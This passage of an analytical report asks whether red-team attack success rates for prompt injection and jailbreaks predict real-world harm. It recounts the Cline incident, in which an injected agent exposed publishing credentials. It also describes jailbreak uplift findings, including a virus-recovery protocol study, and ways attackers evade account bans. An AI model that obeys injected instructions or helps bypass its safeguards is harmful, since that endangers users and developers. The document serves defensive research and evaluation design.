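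*Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent* concluded that the attacker had found a security researcher's test exploit, which showed that the system could be compromised, and had used it to compromise the system before the researcher chose to publicise it.

Cline could have learned little about the size of the risk from a measured attack success rate for Claude. The damage was possible because the agent's workflow gave an attacker a route to the publishing credentials. Without that route, the injection could have succeeded just as often against the same model and done very little damage.

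The unauthorised version had about 4,000 downloads in the eight hours before its removal. If downloads came at a steady rate of about 500 an hour, removing it after one hour would have prevented around 3,500. Fewer than 4,000 users may have been affected, because some downloads could have been repeats or automated.

Cline described OpenClaw as non-malicious and found no evidence that the attack had exposed users' data. The harm was modest partly because of what the attacker chose to install. Someone with the same credentials could have distributed software that stole passwords, and the injection's success rate would have been the same.

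### What a jailbreak adds

Jailbreaks lead to harm less directly, because someone still has to use the information the model produces. In 2025, Panfilov and colleagues described the real-world harm from jailbroken models as rather limited, if any. The AI Security Institute similarly warns that getting a model to comply may not indicate risk, since the answer could be wrong or too hard for a novice to follow.

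Those reassurances are weaker than they may seem. The institute reports that its universal jailbreaks extract answers nearly as accurate as those of a similarly capable model without safeguards. It also asked people without a scientific background to write a laboratory protocol for recovering a virus. The odds of writing a feasible protocol were 4.7 times as high for those who used advanced AI models as for those who had only the internet. If 20% of the internet group had succeeded, that ratio would mean about 54% of the AI group had too.

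Causing an outbreak takes several more steps after writing a protocol, and those steps require materials, laboratory skill and a wish to do harm. For this kind of misuse, N may be tiny and h enormous, so a year without an incident is weak evidence of safety. If a catastrophic misuse has a 2% chance each year, there is about an 82% chance that ten years will pass without one.

### Why test results and incidents may not match

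Different sources cover different parts of the four steps. Nasr and colleagues and the AI Security Institute measured what attackers can do in tests, Khodayari and colleagues and Google looked for attempted attacks in public places, and the AI Incident Database describes individual cases. Finding out whether test rates predict harm would require attack rates measured the same way for many models before release, along with data on later incidents and how much each model was used.

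Even with those data, repairs would complicate the comparison. A developer who finds a 40% success rate before release may delay the model and reduce the rate to 5%. If a study paired the original 40% with the few incidents that followed, the test would look like a poor predictor, even though the developer had used its result to prevent harm. Developers also keep changing their defences after release. Gavish (2026) writes in *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* that a company can't solve prompt injection once and move on.

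A test that allows 200 attempts will also overstate the success of an attacker whose account is banned after ten. The gap is smaller if attackers can easily open new accounts or practise on another model first. Bans do little against prompt injection through a web page, because the attacker doesn't need an account with the service.

Differences in detection could reverse a ranking by incident count, because a company with better monitoring discovers more of the successful attacks on its models and so appears to have more incidents. Jailbreaks are particularly easy to miss because the conversation may look ordinary.

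Companies may also keep quiet about the attacks they discover. The Cline attack was hard to hide because it left an unauthorised package in a public registry. An injected instruction that made an assistant omit one fact from a private summary might leave no public trace. Journalists and researchers also pay more attention to famous products, which could make incidents involving them easier to find.

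Attackers' motives also affect the comparison. People who want money will attack agents that can make payments, whatever those agents' test attack rates. Companies may choose their most robust models for the most sensitive jobs. Those models would then face the most determined attackers, and successful attacks on them would do the most damage, so they could have more serious incidents than weaker models even though their robustness was reducing the harm.

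Small numbers of incidents would make any relationship between test attack rates and harm hard to see. Suppose two models are equally popular and face the same attackers, but one is half as vulnerable, so it averages one publicly known incident a year and the other averages two. If incidents happen independently, the safer model will have at least as many incidents as the other in about 39% of years.

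A large provider could avoid many of these problems with an experiment. It would measure how much a new safeguard reduces the attack success rate in a red-team test, then turn the safeguard on for a random half of its users and use the same methods to look for successful attacks in both groups. Popularity, motives and reporting would be about the same in both groups. If the safeguard cut successful attacks by 80% in the test but only 20% in use, the provider would know that the test had overstated the safeguard's value.

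The results would be easier to interpret for prompt injection than for jailbreaks. Someone who plants instructions on a public website usually can't tell which visitors have the safeguard. But a jailbreaker whose attempts fail can open another account, which may be in the half without the safeguard. This would increase the number of successful jailbreaks in that half and make the safeguard look more effective than it was.
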